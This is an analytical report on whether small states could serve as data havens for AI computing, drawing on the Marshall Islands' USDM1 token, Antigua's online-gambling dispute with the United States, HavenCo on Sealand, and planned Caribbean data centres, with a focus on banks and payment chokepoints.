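A 2022 law is a better test because people have used it. It lets decentralized autonomous organizations, which are run largely by software on a blockchain, register as local companies. The IMF counted 196 of them in August 2025, up from 142 ten months earlier. It had asked the government to stop registering new ones until it could supervise them properly, but the government kept registering them. The last correspondent bank has stayed despite this, although the IMF thinks the country could still lose the account because of weak oversight of these organizations.

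American protection makes the result hard to apply elsewhere, as Australia's does in Nauru.

### A government bond that works like digital dollars

The government's next project was USDM1, a dollar-based token launched in late 2025. It is legally a government bond but works much like a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to redeem for dollars or another currency. A US trust holds the short-term US Treasury bills and cash that back it. Holders can redeem it at face value and earn slightly less interest than the Treasury bills pay.

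The private company running the project estimated that USDM1 could earn the government $8.5 million a year. The estimate assumed that USDM1 would win 1% of the world's stablecoin market and that Treasury bills would yield about 5%. The IMF thought such a market share increasingly unlikely and noted that yields had averaged only about 1.5% over 20 years.

It also repeated its earlier warning that a worldwide launch could endanger the last correspondent relationship, because the authorities had not studied how criminals might misuse USDM1 and lacked the skills and tools to supervise it. The government replied that the risks were manageable because Treasury bills fully backed the token and American experts were helping.

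The government went ahead. *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261203)* (Kiffmeister, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the government announced that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had declared the bond's registration effective. USDM1 seems less likely than the SOV to alarm a correspondent bank, since it falls under New York law and holders can redeem it for dollars. But it depends on American institutions that could refuse to serve a customer.

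So far the token has done little to replace banks at home. The trust fund's rules allow basic income payments only by direct deposit or paper cheque. According to Island Times' *Marshall Islands digital currency debuts this month in limited form* (2026), recipients who wanted USDM1 therefore had to choose a cheque from the social security agency and have it converted into the token in a digital wallet called Lomalo. The agency had to keep a copy of the voided cheque for auditors. In March 2026 recipients could not yet cash out directly from the wallet, and only a few local businesses were testing payments.

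The Stellar Development Foundation's *World's First On-Chain Disbursement of Universal Basic Income* gives a more impressive account. The foundation supports the blockchain on which the government first issued USDM1, and gave a multimillion-dollar grant to develop the token. But Bryan Edejer, who runs the social security agency, said the agency had made no payments to the wallet in the first round. Both accounts could be true if someone converted the money afterwards.

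The token has since become somewhat easier to use. Dandan (2026), in *Marshall Islands digital money gets FEMM exposure*, reported that Pacific finance ministers would be able to try it at a night market in Majuro in June. The Bank of Guam was accepting it by December, according to FinWave Japan's *マーシャル諸島、利付の米国債担保オンチェーン国債USDM1のSEC登録が有効と発表* (2026). This may let holders turn tokens into bank money, but through a bank that already had direct access to the United States.

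### Can a dollar token replace a correspondent?

Suppose an importer in Majuro wants to use a dollar stablecoin to pay $100,000 to the generator maker in Texas:

1. The importer buys the tokens. If its money is in a local bank and the seller is abroad, the bank has to send the seller dollars through a correspondent.
2. The importer sends the tokens to the maker's digital wallet. This usually takes minutes at most and does not involve a bank.
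3. The maker keeps the tokens, spends them or exchanges them for dollars. If it wants the dollars in its bank account, its bank may ask where the money came from.

The token replaces only the transfer of money between countries. If the Bank of Marshall Islands lost its correspondent bank, its depositors could not use their deposits to buy tokens abroad. They could still buy tokens from other residents, who might have received them from relatives overseas or foreign customers. But without another source of dollars, the country could spend only as many tokens abroad as it received from abroad.

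A company that earned tokens from abroad could avoid the first step. A data haven whose foreign customers paid in stablecoins could pay any supplier that accepted them without using an island bank. A supplier that wanted bank money would need a dealer to convert the tokens, and the dealer's bank could object to the purchase just as a correspondent could. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest dollar stablecoins, can also freeze tokens, so an American order to stop a payment might still work.

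Tokens are more promising for payments within a country. The Lowy Institute describes digital payment systems in the Pacific as a substitute for banking that can no longer meet basic needs. Kiffmeister (2026), in *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261008)*, summarizes a paper on the Marshall Islands and three other small states that use the US dollar. The paper examines whether digital money could keep circulating inside such a country after correspondent banks leave. If it could, residents could keep paying each other, but this would not give them more dollars to spend on imports.

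A token meant as a back-up for the correspondent bank could help to drive that bank away. The IMF warns that if residents moved their deposits into USDM1, banks would have less business in the country and less reason to serve it.

### The volumes so far

The amounts in the Marshall Islands have been tiny. The IMF put the initial limit on USDM1 at about $100,000, enough to pay for one generator. The global figures below come from Townsend (2026), and the adjusted one is meant to measure real activity.

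| Use | Volume |
| --- | --- |
| Basic income in USDM1, planned for March 2026 | About 100 people, less than $20,000 in total |
| The whole basic income payment that month | About 37,000 people, roughly $6 million |
| Stablecoin transfers worldwide, unadjusted | About $27.6 trillion a year |
| Stablecoin transfers worldwide, adjusted | $5.5–7.6 trillion a year |

A $1 billion chip purchase would be less than 0.02% of even the lower adjusted figure, so the networks could probably handle it. But the totals do not show how much of the money was spent on goods, and a large part of it could be trading in other cryptocurrencies. USDM1's uses abroad have also been financial. FinWave Japan reports that the trading firms Virtu Financial and Tradeweb took part in a repo, a short-term loan against collateral, that used the token. The repo shows that financial firms will accept USDM1 from each other,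 but it is not evidence that a chip or fuel supplier would accept it from an island.

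## Antigua: online gambling and the blocking of card payments

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 80,000 people, licensed online casinos that ran on servers in Antigua. The casinos were legal there, but most of their customers lived in the United States, where the government considered the business illegal. American banks stopped sending customers' payments to the casinos, whereas in the cases so far an island risked losing its means of paying foreign suppliers. The casinos are a close precedent for a data haven that sells a service to foreigners.

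### A billion-dollar industry that spent little on the island

Antigua developed its online gambling industry to replace falling tourism revenue, according to Antigua News' *Antigua and Barbuda Urges Swift Resolution as 20-Year WTO Dispute with US* (2023). The industry mainly took sports bets, and Americans supplied roughly 80% of its revenue. The most detailed figures are in *United States* (2007), a decision by World Trade Organization (WTO) arbitrators in a case Antigua brought against the United States.

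The arbitrators relied on a private firm, Global Betting and Gaming Consultants (GBGC), for figures on gambling revenue, meaning bets minus winnings. GBGC estimated Antigua's gambling revenue at $1.63 billion in 2001, 46% of the world total and more than twice the country's GDP. Five months earlier it had estimated $2.39 billion for the same year, so the early figures are rough. But Antigua's regulator said that just five operators had reported gross profits of $896 million for 2005, which suggests the scale is about right.

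Antiguans received little of this money. The operators directly employed 1,014 people in 2001, and the industry paid $15.8 million in wages, about 1% of revenue. The government charged flat licence fees, which Antigua described to the arbitrators without giving a total. It introduced a 3% income tax in 2001 but never collected it, and repealed it in 2003. It had also once claimed that gambling made up more than 10% of GDP, but could not trace the source of that figure.

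Much of the rest of the money never came to the island. Antigua told the arbitrators that operators held revenue in foreign banks and bought most of their servers, software, advertising and financial services abroad. The operators did not use Antigua's commercial banks for gambling transactions. A casino could therefore pay a server maker from its foreign account, so the later loss of correspondent banks in the region would not have stopped the payment.

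### How card issuers refused the bets

Suppose someone in Ohio wanted to put $100 into an account at an Antiguan casino:

1. The bettor entered a card number on the casino's website.
2. The casino's bank, which was outside the United States, asked for approval through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The request carried one code for gambling and another for an online sale.
3. The American bank that had issued the card read the codes and approved or refused the payment.
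4. If it approved, it paid the casino's bank through the network and billed the bettor.

GAO's *Internet Gambling* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says that Visa and Mastercard introduced this combination of codes around 1998 and let each bank decide what to do with it. Eight large issuers, which handled more than 80% of American spending on the two networks' cards, adopted blocking policies between early 2000 and June 2002. American Express and Discover refused to sign up casinos as merchants.

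No federal law required the issuers to refuse these payments. They did so because they were worried about unpaid debts and the unclear legal status of online gambling. Some bettors had refused to pay their card bills, arguing that the bank had helped them do something illegal, and some had sued.

According to Mondaq's *Citibank Promises to Block Online Gambling Credit Card Charges*, Bank of America and Chase Manhattan were among the issuers that began blocking these charges before Citibank did. Citibank, which had about 12% of the American credit card market, held out longer. Zagaris (2002), in *Citibank Blocks Use of Credit Cards for Internet Gaming*, reports that it agreed on 14 June 2002 to block the charges, under pressure from New York's authorities and the threat of prosecution. It also agreed to pay $400,000 to groups that counsel gamblers.

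The codes could not distinguish a legal bet from an illegal one, so an American visiting a country where online gambling was legal might still have a card refused. Casinos got around the codes by labelling bets as other kinds of sale or by running them through another merchant's terminal. They also used online payment companies, which could hide the purpose of a payment from the card issuer. PayPal appeared on two thirds of the gambling sites that GAO surveyed in summer 2002. That July, eBay announced that it was buying PayPal and that PayPal would stop serving casinos.

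Some casino operators estimated that banks were refusing four out of five card requests. Analysts cut their forecast for the industry's worldwide revenue in 2003 from $5.0 billion to $4.2 billion. GBGC later put the figure at $5.65 billion. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the industry survived the loss of many card payments.

### Prosecutions of operators

American prosecutors began acting against online gambling before most banks did. In 1998 they charged Jay Cohen, who ran a sports-betting firm in Antigua, and he was convicted in 2000. They relied mainly on the Wire Act, which bans gambling businesses from using interstate or international communication lines to take certain bets.

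The United States acknowledged to the WTO arbitrators that it had difficulty enforcing its laws against operators abroad. But prosecutions can also frighten people who are never charged. Antigua said the three best-known recent cases all involved operators with Antiguan-licensed subsidiaries, while no operator licensed and located in Gibraltar, Malta or Guernsey had faced prosecution. It said many operators moved to such European centres between 2001 and 2003 because they expected to be safer there.

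### What the 2006 Act requires of banks

Congress had been considering a law against gambling payments for years. In October 2002 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban accepting cards, cheques and electronic transfers for illegal online gambling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Gambling* (2002). A similar law, the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, followed in October 2006.

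The Act has two main parts. One forbids gambling businesses from knowingly accepting payments for unlawful online bets. Its wording covers a casino in Antigua, but American authorities would have the same trouble enforcing it there as they had with the Wire Act.

The other part of the Act works through companies that American authorities can reach. It required the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules obliging banks, card networks and money-transfer firms to have procedures for identifying and blocking the payments. They issued the rules in 2008, and compliance became compulsory in June 2010. Card companies can comply by using transaction codes, so the Act largely turned what the big issuers were already doing into a legal duty.

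The Act relies on other federal and state laws to define which bets are unlawful. It also protects a bank from liability for blocking a payment that the bank reasonably believes is unlawful, so a bank that is unsure has good reason to refuse the payment.

The Act imposes no duties on Antigua's government or banks. It also does not restrict what a casino buys, because a payment from a casino to a server maker is not a bet.

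### How much of the decline came from American measures

The figures below come from GBGC and from Antigua's gambling regulator, as the arbitrators present them. The last column is the revenue of Central and South America and the Caribbean minus Antigua's.

| Year | Antigua's revenue | Direct employees in Antigua | Antigua's share of world revenue | Revenue of the rest of the region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
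| 2001 | $1,630 million | 1,014 | 46% | $767 million |
| 2002 | $1,693 million | 328 | 39% | $946 million |
| 2003 | $1,185 million | 431 | 21% | $1,491 million |
| 2004 | $1,145 million | 492 | 13% | $1,950 million |
| 2005 | $1,138 million | 628 | 10% | $2,094 million |
| 2006 | $1,086 million | 442 | 7% | $2,066 million |

Antigua's gambling revenue fell by a third over these five years, while its neighbours' revenue nearly tripled. In 2003 alone, Antigua lost $508 million and the rest of the region gained $545 million. GBGC assigns revenue to the place where the servers are, so some of this shift may come from firms that moved to another island.

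American card issuers also refused payments to casinos in Costa Rica and Curaçao, so blocking alone cannot explain why Antigua did so much worse. The United States argued that Antigua had lost its early lead to competitors. Antigua accepted that it would have lost some of its world market share anyway, because online poker was growing fast and Antigua specialized in sports betting. But it blamed its falling revenue on American measures.

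The arbitrators rejected both positions. They first assumed that Antigua would have kept its 2001 revenue from American customers without the American measures, which gave an average loss of $304 million a year from 2002 to 2006. They then reduced each year's loss in line with the fall in Antigua's share of its region's revenue. That share had halved by 2006, so they attributed about half of that year's loss to the American measures. The average fell to $164 million, or 54% of the original figure. A second estimate, based on the number of employees, fell from $196 million to $128 million, or 65% of the original.

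The arbitrators' method may understate the harm. If an operator moved from Antigua to Costa Rica because it feared prosecution, the method would attribute the lost revenue to competition. The arbitrators saw no reason to think that American measures affected Antigua differently from its neighbours, although they acknowledged that Antiguan operators may have faced prosecutions.

Jobs didn't follow revenue. Two thirds of them disappeared in 2002, when revenue rose slightly, and some came back while revenue was falling. The United States used this mismatch to question GBGC's estimates and considered the job numbers more useful. The employment figures are probably also a better guide to what Antiguans lost, since so little of the revenue reached the island.

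Both series end too early to show the effect of the 2006 Act. Antigua told the arbitrators that the Act had had a massive adverse impact, but its figures for losses after 2006 were all projections.

### What Antigua won at the WTO

Antigua filed its complaint in 2003. In April 2005 the WTO's appeal body ruled that the United States had committed itself to opening its market to foreign gambling services. It accepted that a ban on online betting could be necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies taking online bets on horse races. IP-Watch (2017) reported that Antigua's ambassador, Ronald Sanders, later told the WTO that the United States could not use a "morals defense". This simplifies the ruling, because the defence failed only over horse racing.

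Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, while the United States put the loss at about $500,000. Because the ruling was narrow, the arbitrators counted only betting on horse races, which they put at 11% of gambling. After adjusting for growing demand, they arrived at $21 million a year, much less than their own estimates of what American measures had cost the industry as a whole.

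The award also did not oblige the United States to pay Antigua. A country that wins a WTO case can normally retaliate by restricting imports, but Antigua's total trade with the United States was worth about $180 million a year, less than 0.02% of American exports. New tariffs would mostly have raised prices for Antiguans. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua seek permission to suspend American copyrights, patents and trademarks instead.

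The WTO gave that permission in 2013. Managing IP's *WTO agrees Antigua and Barbuda can ignore US IP rights* suggested that Antigua could now open an officially approved pirate site for American music, films and software. But the $21 million limit still applied, and suspended rights are hard to value. As of January 2025, Antigua had chosen to seek a settlement and received no money, according to the Jamaica Observer (2025).

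The two governments still disagree widely over compensation. In 2018 the American ambassador to the WTO called Antigua's demands "extreme" and said that the rules did not provide for monetary payments. Sanders replied that none of the American offers came to even 1% of the damage. He put Antigua's losses at $315 million, equal to 15 years of the annual award.

Changes in American law have not settled the dispute either. In December 2011 the US Justice Department announced that many forms of online gambling did not violate federal law. Antigua's government called this a "game changer" and said it would return to the WTO, according to WTO Center's *Antigua to push WTO enforcement of 2005 US gambling ruling*. But the department still considered online sports betting, Antigua's main business, illegal.

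The US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, lists the dispute as pending. Wilkinson (2026), in *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*, reported in August that the United States was still refusing to pay.

### Blocking income and blocking purchases

American measures made it harder for the casinos to earn money, but not to spend the money they already had. A casino with $1 million in a foreign account could still use it to buy servers.

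| | Blocking income | Blocking purchases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can refuse the payment | The customer's bank or card network | The buyer's bank, the supplier's bank or a correspondent between them |
| Payments to find | Many small ones that carry a code for the type of business | A few large ones, which may look like ordinary trade |
| Effect on the business | It gradually runs short of money | It cannot get the equipment, however much money it has |
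| Ways around it | Other payment methods, or customers in other countries | Another bank, buyer or supplier |

Blocking payments rarely stops all income. If Americans had supplied 80% of the casinos' revenue, all by card, and had given up whenever a bank refused, refusing four out of five requests would have cut revenue by 64%. Antigua's gambling revenue fell by 33% between 2001 and 2006, partly because of competition. Growing demand hid some of the damage, but many customers evidently found another card that worked or another way to pay.

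Even a partial block on customers' payments can stop a data haven from buying chips if it needs to borrow the money. The casinos grew before most card issuers began refusing payments, and their servers cost little compared with their revenue. The operator of an AI cluster has to pay for its chips before earning anything from them. Suppose a data haven borrows $1 billion for chips and expects $600 million a year from foreign customers, with running costs of $200 million. Ignoring interest, it could repay the loan in two and a half years. If blocking cut its income by a third, repayment would take five years, by which time the chips might be obsolete. If blocking cut its income by 64%, repayment would take more than 60 years. A lender that expected such a block would probably refuse the loan, and the haven could not buy the chips even if every bank was willing to process the payment for them.

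### Which data havens resemble the casinos

A data haven that sells computing to foreign customers could lose their payments as Antigua's casinos did. The customers' governments could pass a law like the 2006 Act and make their own banks refuse the payments, without needing the island's cooperation. The haven could keep its money in a foreign bank, as the casinos did, but this would not help if the customers' banks never sent the payments.

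Merchant codes would work less well against computing than against gambling. A code for cloud computing would also catch lawful providers, so banks would need a list of the haven's companies, and the haven could then sell through resellers. Companies that rent large amounts of computing also tend to pay by bank transfer, which does not carry a merchant code. However, a haven with a few large customers would be vulnerable in a way that a casino with thousands of anonymous bettors was not, because a government could forbid the haven's customers to buy from it.

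A law against customer payments, like the one used against the casinos, would not affect a data haven that a single owner finances for its own use, because such a haven has no customers. A company that trains its own models on an island could pay for the chips with money it already holds in Singapore or New York. To stop it, a government would have to block the purchase itself, freeze the owner's accounts or act against the owner's other businesses. But if the owner later sold access to its models, users' payments could be blocked in the same way as bets.

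## HavenCo on Sealand: how a data haven paid its bills

HavenCo, the best-known attempt to build a data haven, opened in 2000 on Sealand, a sea fort that no government recognizes as a state. Sealand therefore lacked the recognition that allowed Antigua to take the United States to the WTO. HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them online casinos.

The fort, which its owners call the Principality of Sealand, is a platform 120 feet by 50 feet on two concrete legs, about seven miles off the English coast. Britain built it during the Second World War. Roy Bates, a former army major who had run a pirate radio station, occupied it in the 1960s and declared himself its prince. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters to twelve miles, which put the fort inside them, but it has largely left the Bates family alone.

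In *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, the law professor James Grimmelmann (2012) pieced together HavenCo's story from company documents and the founders' recollections. After leaving the company, co-founder Ryan Lackey (2003) gave his own account in *HavenCo*, his slides for a hacker conference talk. Lackey had run the servers and lived on the platform, so he knew the business well, but he also said it owed him $220,000.

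### A company registered on land

Lackey met Sean Hastings, another programmer, at a 1998 conference in Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean where several internet companies had already set up. The two men decided against a data haven there because the island banned gambling and pornography and its courts could close a company down, while Sealand had almost no laws.

They did not incorporate HavenCo in Sealand, however. They incorporated it in Anguilla and later reincorporated it in Cyprus so that it could issue shares, which it never did. HavenCo Limited was also on the English companies register from August 2000 until 2005. A Lifeboat Foundation biography of Hastings says the second incorporation was in the Channel Islands, not Cyprus. Grimmelmann also says Cyprus, but his source is Lackey, so he does not independently confirm Lackey's account.

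It is not clear where HavenCo banked. A company registered in England or Cyprus could have applied for an ordinary account there, but much of the money Lackey describes never passed through a company account. Investors sent small amounts by credit card and through the money-transfer firm Western Union. The security guards were paid in cash from personal accounts, and Lackey ran his own credit cards up to their limits to pay them. The banks behind these payments were dealing with individual customers and may never have heard of Sealand.

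### Raising $1.1 million and forecasting $65 million

HavenCo launched with a cover story in *Wired* magazine, *Welcome to Sealand. Now Bugger Off* (Garfinkel, 2000), which listed the first investors. Avi Freedman, a network engineer, was putting in $500,000, and Joichi Ito, a Japanese internet entrepreneur, $200,000. An anonymous group had added $400,000. The total was $1.1 million, and the founders expected another $2.5 million. Computerworld's *HavenCo uncharted waters* put the target at $3 million. Lackey says the founders never raised the full amount, even during the dot-com boom, because they were too disorganized.

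HavenCo's forecasts were extremely optimistic. The business plan predicted revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. The company's chairman told Garfinkel to expect profits of $50 million to $100 million by then, the top of which was well above the plan's revenue forecast. At $750 a month, the price of its cheapest hosting in 2001, HavenCo would have needed more than 7,000 customers to take in $65 million a year.

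The plans below come from Garfinkel and Grimmelmann, and the outcomes mostly from Lackey.

| | Plan in 2000 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | Enough for $65 million in revenue | About ten |
| Equipment | Racks of servers filling the fort's legs | Five racks, mostly empty |
| Network | Nearly 1 gigabit per second over three separate links | 128 kilobits per second by satellite, then 8 megabits per second from January 2001 |
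| People on board | Four guards and six network staff | One or two people |
| Payments to the Bates family | $250,000 in cash and shares, then large sums on a fixed schedule | Behind schedule, and no shares issued |

HavenCo hid much of this at the time. Staff told visiting reporters that there were more servers downstairs, but these were a few obsolete PCs that were switched off. In July 2002, the programme for another hacker conference, listed in InfoconDB's *The Ultimate Co-location Site* (2002), still described HavenCo as "fully operational". HavenCo also told a reporter that year that it had been profitable since 2001. Lackey later explained that it had only covered its cash costs, and only by not paying salaries.

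### Servers, diesel and network links

Almost everything HavenCo used came from companies on land. Garfinkel joined a weekly supply run in March 2000. The boat left Southend-on-Sea, where Roy Bates's son Michael ran a shellfish business, and took five hours to reach the fort. It carried food and drinking water for a crew of two, along with steel girders and welding equipment for a new crane to replace one that could barely lift 800 pounds. Diesel generators supplied the electricity. Their fuel presumably also came from England, and HavenCo was building a tank to hold a year's supply.

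HavenCo did not let customers send their own machines. In Slashdot's *Answers From Sealand*, Lackey said the company would order whatever equipment customers wanted from established makers such as Sun and Juniper, then install it for them. For the maker, this would have been a routine sale of ordinary equipment to a registered company.

The network links caused far more trouble. HavenCo planned to use a satellite connection, a microwave link to the English coast and an undersea fibre-optic cable. Winstar, the microwave supplier, did not deliver its link in time. Until the winter, HavenCo depended on a single consumer satellite terminal, about as fast as a good home connection of the day. In January 2001 it got a faster link, which ran over leased lines from London to an office building in Felixstowe and then by radio to the fort.

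Winstar later went bankrupt, and Sealand lost this connection for more than two months. Grimmelmann points out that the dot-com crash did more to cut Sealand's links than any government did. HavenCo had a satellite link working again within a week, but it was so slow that many customers left.

Depending on these companies also limited what HavenCo could host. Jo Hastings, Sean's wife and another founder, told Garfinkel that Freedman had insisted on rules that would give internet providers and the police no reason to cut the links to shore. HavenCo therefore banned spam, although it was generally legal at the time.

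Sealand relied on Britain in emergencies too. When a fire broke out in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter took the only person on board to hospital, and the rescue services decided not to charge for putting out the fire.

### How customers paid, and how they got paid

HavenCo wanted to let customers hide their identities, and Lackey told Slashdot that anonymous payment was "perhaps the trickiest part". He suggested cash or online payment systems that let people use a pseudonym. It is not clear which methods customers used.

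Customers found it harder to collect money than to pay HavenCo. An online casino needs a payment processor to accept cards, and HavenCo had none to offer. Lackey says this "crippled new customers". Prospective customers generally had to set up a company and open a bank account in another country. They then usually rented a server there too and rarely came back to Sealand.

Lackey wanted to launch an anonymous electronic currency at HavenCo, backed by 10 kilograms of gold, which might have reduced this dependence on banks. The Bates family and their advisers refused, and Grimmelmann reports that they worried it would look like money laundering. Gamblers would also still have needed a bank or a card to buy the currency, as with the Marshall Islands' tokens.

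### Why HavenCo failed

In The Laboratorium's *And We Are Live at Ars Technica* (2012), Grimmelmann called HavenCo's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. The company had too few customers, too little capital, an unreliable connection and a quarrel with its landlord, and each problem made the others worse.

Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law to protect it. Sealand had no independent courts or other institutions that could make its rulers keep their promises. He also explains why so few customers came. HavenCo's founders imagined a multinational company keeping its email on Sealand, beyond the reach of any court. But a court can order a company to produce any data it controls, wherever the servers are, and can punish executives who refuse. To avoid this, the company would have to move its whole business out of the court's reach,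 and Sealand had no room for that.

Other potential customers had cheaper options. Material illegal in one country was often legal in another, and ordinary hosting cost about a tenth as much as HavenCo's. The exiled Tibetan government, the only client HavenCo named at its launch, later moved its website to a company in Arkansas. Professional criminals could rent servers with stolen credit cards, and people who wanted pirated music could get it free through file-sharing networks.

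This argument is persuasive, but HavenCo never tested demand properly. The founders spent so much time with reporters after the launch that they lost or mishandled almost all early inquiries. Lackey also says new customers were arriving faster in 2001, before the worst of the trouble. A better-run company might have won more business, though probably not thousands of customers.

Much of HavenCo's bad service came from a lack of capital. The company could not afford the backup links it had planned, so it lost its connection when one supplier failed. It also could not pay the Bates family on schedule. Michael Bates was both HavenCo's chief executive and Sealand's acting ruler, and at first he accepted late payment.

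That informal arrangement broke down after an adviser to the Bates family became involved in late 2001. The adviser thought HavenCo's customers could damage Sealand's campaign for recognition. In 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, wanted to stream films from Sealand, showing each legally bought DVD to one viewer at a time. The Bates family turned him down, fearing the United States would press Britain to act against them. Lackey counted Tan's proposal among several large and potentially profitable ones that year.

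The final dispute was partly about billing. According to Lackey, the adviser demanded that his own girlfriend, who lived in Britain, take over customers' mail and billing records, and Lackey refused for security reasons. In November 2002 Lackey agreed that the Bates family would take over HavenCo and start repaying its debts, but he says they broke the agreement within five days and kept his personal servers. Michael Bates disputes this. He says that he too put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo and received almost nothing, and that Lackey's secrecy had destroyed his trust. The company continued under the family with much stricter rules, and its website went offline in 2008.

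Weak demand was probably a more basic cause of HavenCo's failure than the lack of law, which Grimmelmann stresses. More money would have bought a second link and more time, but HavenCo would still have been charging ten times the normal price for something few businesses needed. The company was already stagnating when the quarrel began, although the family helped to keep it small by refusing new customers.

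### Did banks refuse to serve it?

No bank is known to have refused HavenCo an account or blocked one of its purchases. The lack of payment processing contributed to its failure by driving away customers, but Lackey does not say whether processors turned HavenCo down or it never made the arrangements.

Some writers give banks a larger role. According to Grimmelmann, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argue in *Who Controls the Internet?* that governments defeated HavenCo through their power over intermediaries, especially banks. Grimmelmann considers this incomplete rather than wrong. Lackey's account supports only a weaker version, in which customers chose countries where they could get a bank account, without any government having to act against HavenCo. One lesson he drew was that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks".

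### What carries over to an AI cluster

HavenCo shows that a data haven can buy equipment without a local bank. Sealand had no banking system, and the people behind HavenCo paid its bills with money they held elsewhere, just as a foreign company can pay for an island's chips from an account in New York.

HavenCo's servers were ordinary goods, and neither Britain nor the United States is known to have asked a supplier or a bank to refuse its business. A $1 billion order for chips would be about 900 times the investment that HavenCo announced, and nobody could pay for it with credit cards and Western Union transfers. Both the bank and the chip supplier would examine a payment of that size closely. HavenCo's experience is therefore very little evidence of whether such an order would go through.

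The takeover is more relevant, because whoever controls the site can keep the equipment. Lackey considered suing, but he expected the case to cost more than he would recover. He also thought a court would probably rule that Sealand was not a sovereign state, which would have removed the reason for putting servers there. The owner of a $1 billion cluster, or a bank lending money for it, would have much more to lose and would probably want a contract with the host government that foreign courts could enforce. Grimmelmann explains that HavenCo could not have relied on such a contract, because a foreign court that could hold Sealand to account for seizing servers could also hold it to account for what those servers were doing.

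## Data centres in small states today: who owns them and who pays

HavenCo's founders chose Sealand because they did not want any larger country's law to apply to their servers. But among large data centre projects outside the United States whose operator is known, those run by American companies account for most of the investment, and American authorities can still give these companies orders. These companies can also pay for their equipment from home. A small state that invites one in avoids most of the payment problem, but gives up much of what would make it a data haven.

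### Who runs data centres outside the United States

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), Richardson, Yi and colleagues examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries. In mid-2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where this produced nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They checked every entry by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports.

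The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so they used reported investment, $360 billion in total, as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
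| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues put foreign operators' share of investment at about 53%, the sum of the American and Chinese shares. But most of the Chinese investment is in China, where those companies are not foreign. Without that domestic investment, the foreign share is about 49%. A bigger problem is that the operator is unknown for over a third of the investment. Among projects with a known operator, American companies run about 75% by value.

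American companies were operators, owners, funders or hardware suppliers in projects worth 93% of the AI investment. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs.

These figures are a poor guide to small states because a few huge projects in large countries dominate the totals. The search relied on public announcements, so it would probably have missed any data haven that avoided publicity.

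### What jurisdiction gives the host state

Jurisdiction is a government's legal authority over people, companies or activities. If an American company runs a data centre in Guyana, Guyana has jurisdiction because the site is on its territory, and the United States has jurisdiction because the company is American. The customers' governments may also claim jurisdiction.

Jurisdiction over a data centre does not give a government full control of it. Guyana could send in the police, cut off the power or seize the machines, but it could not easily force the company to keep repairing them or updating their software if the United States forbade it. The United States could not send its own police, but it could order the company to drop a customer or hand over data. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws requiring their companies to provide data wherever they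 store it. If two governments give conflicting orders, the outcome depends on their power to enforce them, their agreements with each other and what the company chooses to do.

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. About 54% is in the United States, and they assume that American companies run 48% of the rest, which adds 22 percentage points. The estimate is rough because they measure capacity by investment and count planned sites as if they existed.

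A state that wants to escape American rules could insist on a local operator, but that operator would have to raise its own money and might have to pay for the chips through a local bank. Using a local operator therefore gives a data haven the most independence, but also leaves it most exposed to the loss of correspondent banks.

### Plans in Guyana, Trinidad and Tobago, and Jamaica

Three small states in the Caribbean region have announced plans for large AI data centres since late 2025. Each plan is based on a memorandum of understanding, which records the parties' intention to explore a project.

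| | Guyana | Trinidad and Tobago: EY | Trinidad and Tobago: Hummingbird | Jamaica |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned power | Up to 100 megawatts (MW) | 300 MW | 150 MW, perhaps over 500 MW later | Not announced |
| Owner or developer | Cerebras, an American chip company | Not named; EY would find partners | Hummingbird AI Holdings, based in Florida | An unnamed overseas investor |
| Financier | Cerebras; amount not given | Not named | Unclear | Private; not named |
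| Chip supplier | Cerebras | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Energy | Natural gas | Unclear | Undecided | Solar and batteries, with gas as back-up |
| Legal terms | New data protection laws promised | Framework for cooperation | Framework for cooperation and due diligence | Special economic zone, if approved |
| Built by late 2026 | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it | No |

Guyana's project is the best defined. In November 2025, Cerebras (2025) announced that it would invest in a data centre at Wales, near the capital, and install its own CS-3 machines there. The site would mainly sell computing to foreign customers. According to the local news site Guyana Standard, the site's 100 MW equals about 45% of the country's peak electricity demand, and the power would be generated from gas delivered by a new pipeline and would bypass the public grid.

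The government is building a 300 MW gas power plant next door, which will use the same pipeline. Silva (2026) reported in *Guyana Gas-to-Energy Plant Targets December First Fire at Wales* that the plant was due to start up around 4 December 2026, with only 57 MW ready by the end of the year. The industry directory Data Center Map still lists the data centre as "Announced", which is weak evidence that construction has not begun.

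Guyana does not seem to be offering Cerebras a way to avoid regulation. The memorandum provides for new laws on data sovereignty and protection, although Cerebras has not said what they would contain. The Rio Times' *Guyana Leader Meets US Commerce Head 21 Oct* (2026) reported that President Irfaan Ali had discussed data centres with US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick's department administers American export controls on advanced chips, so a country that wants those chips has good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

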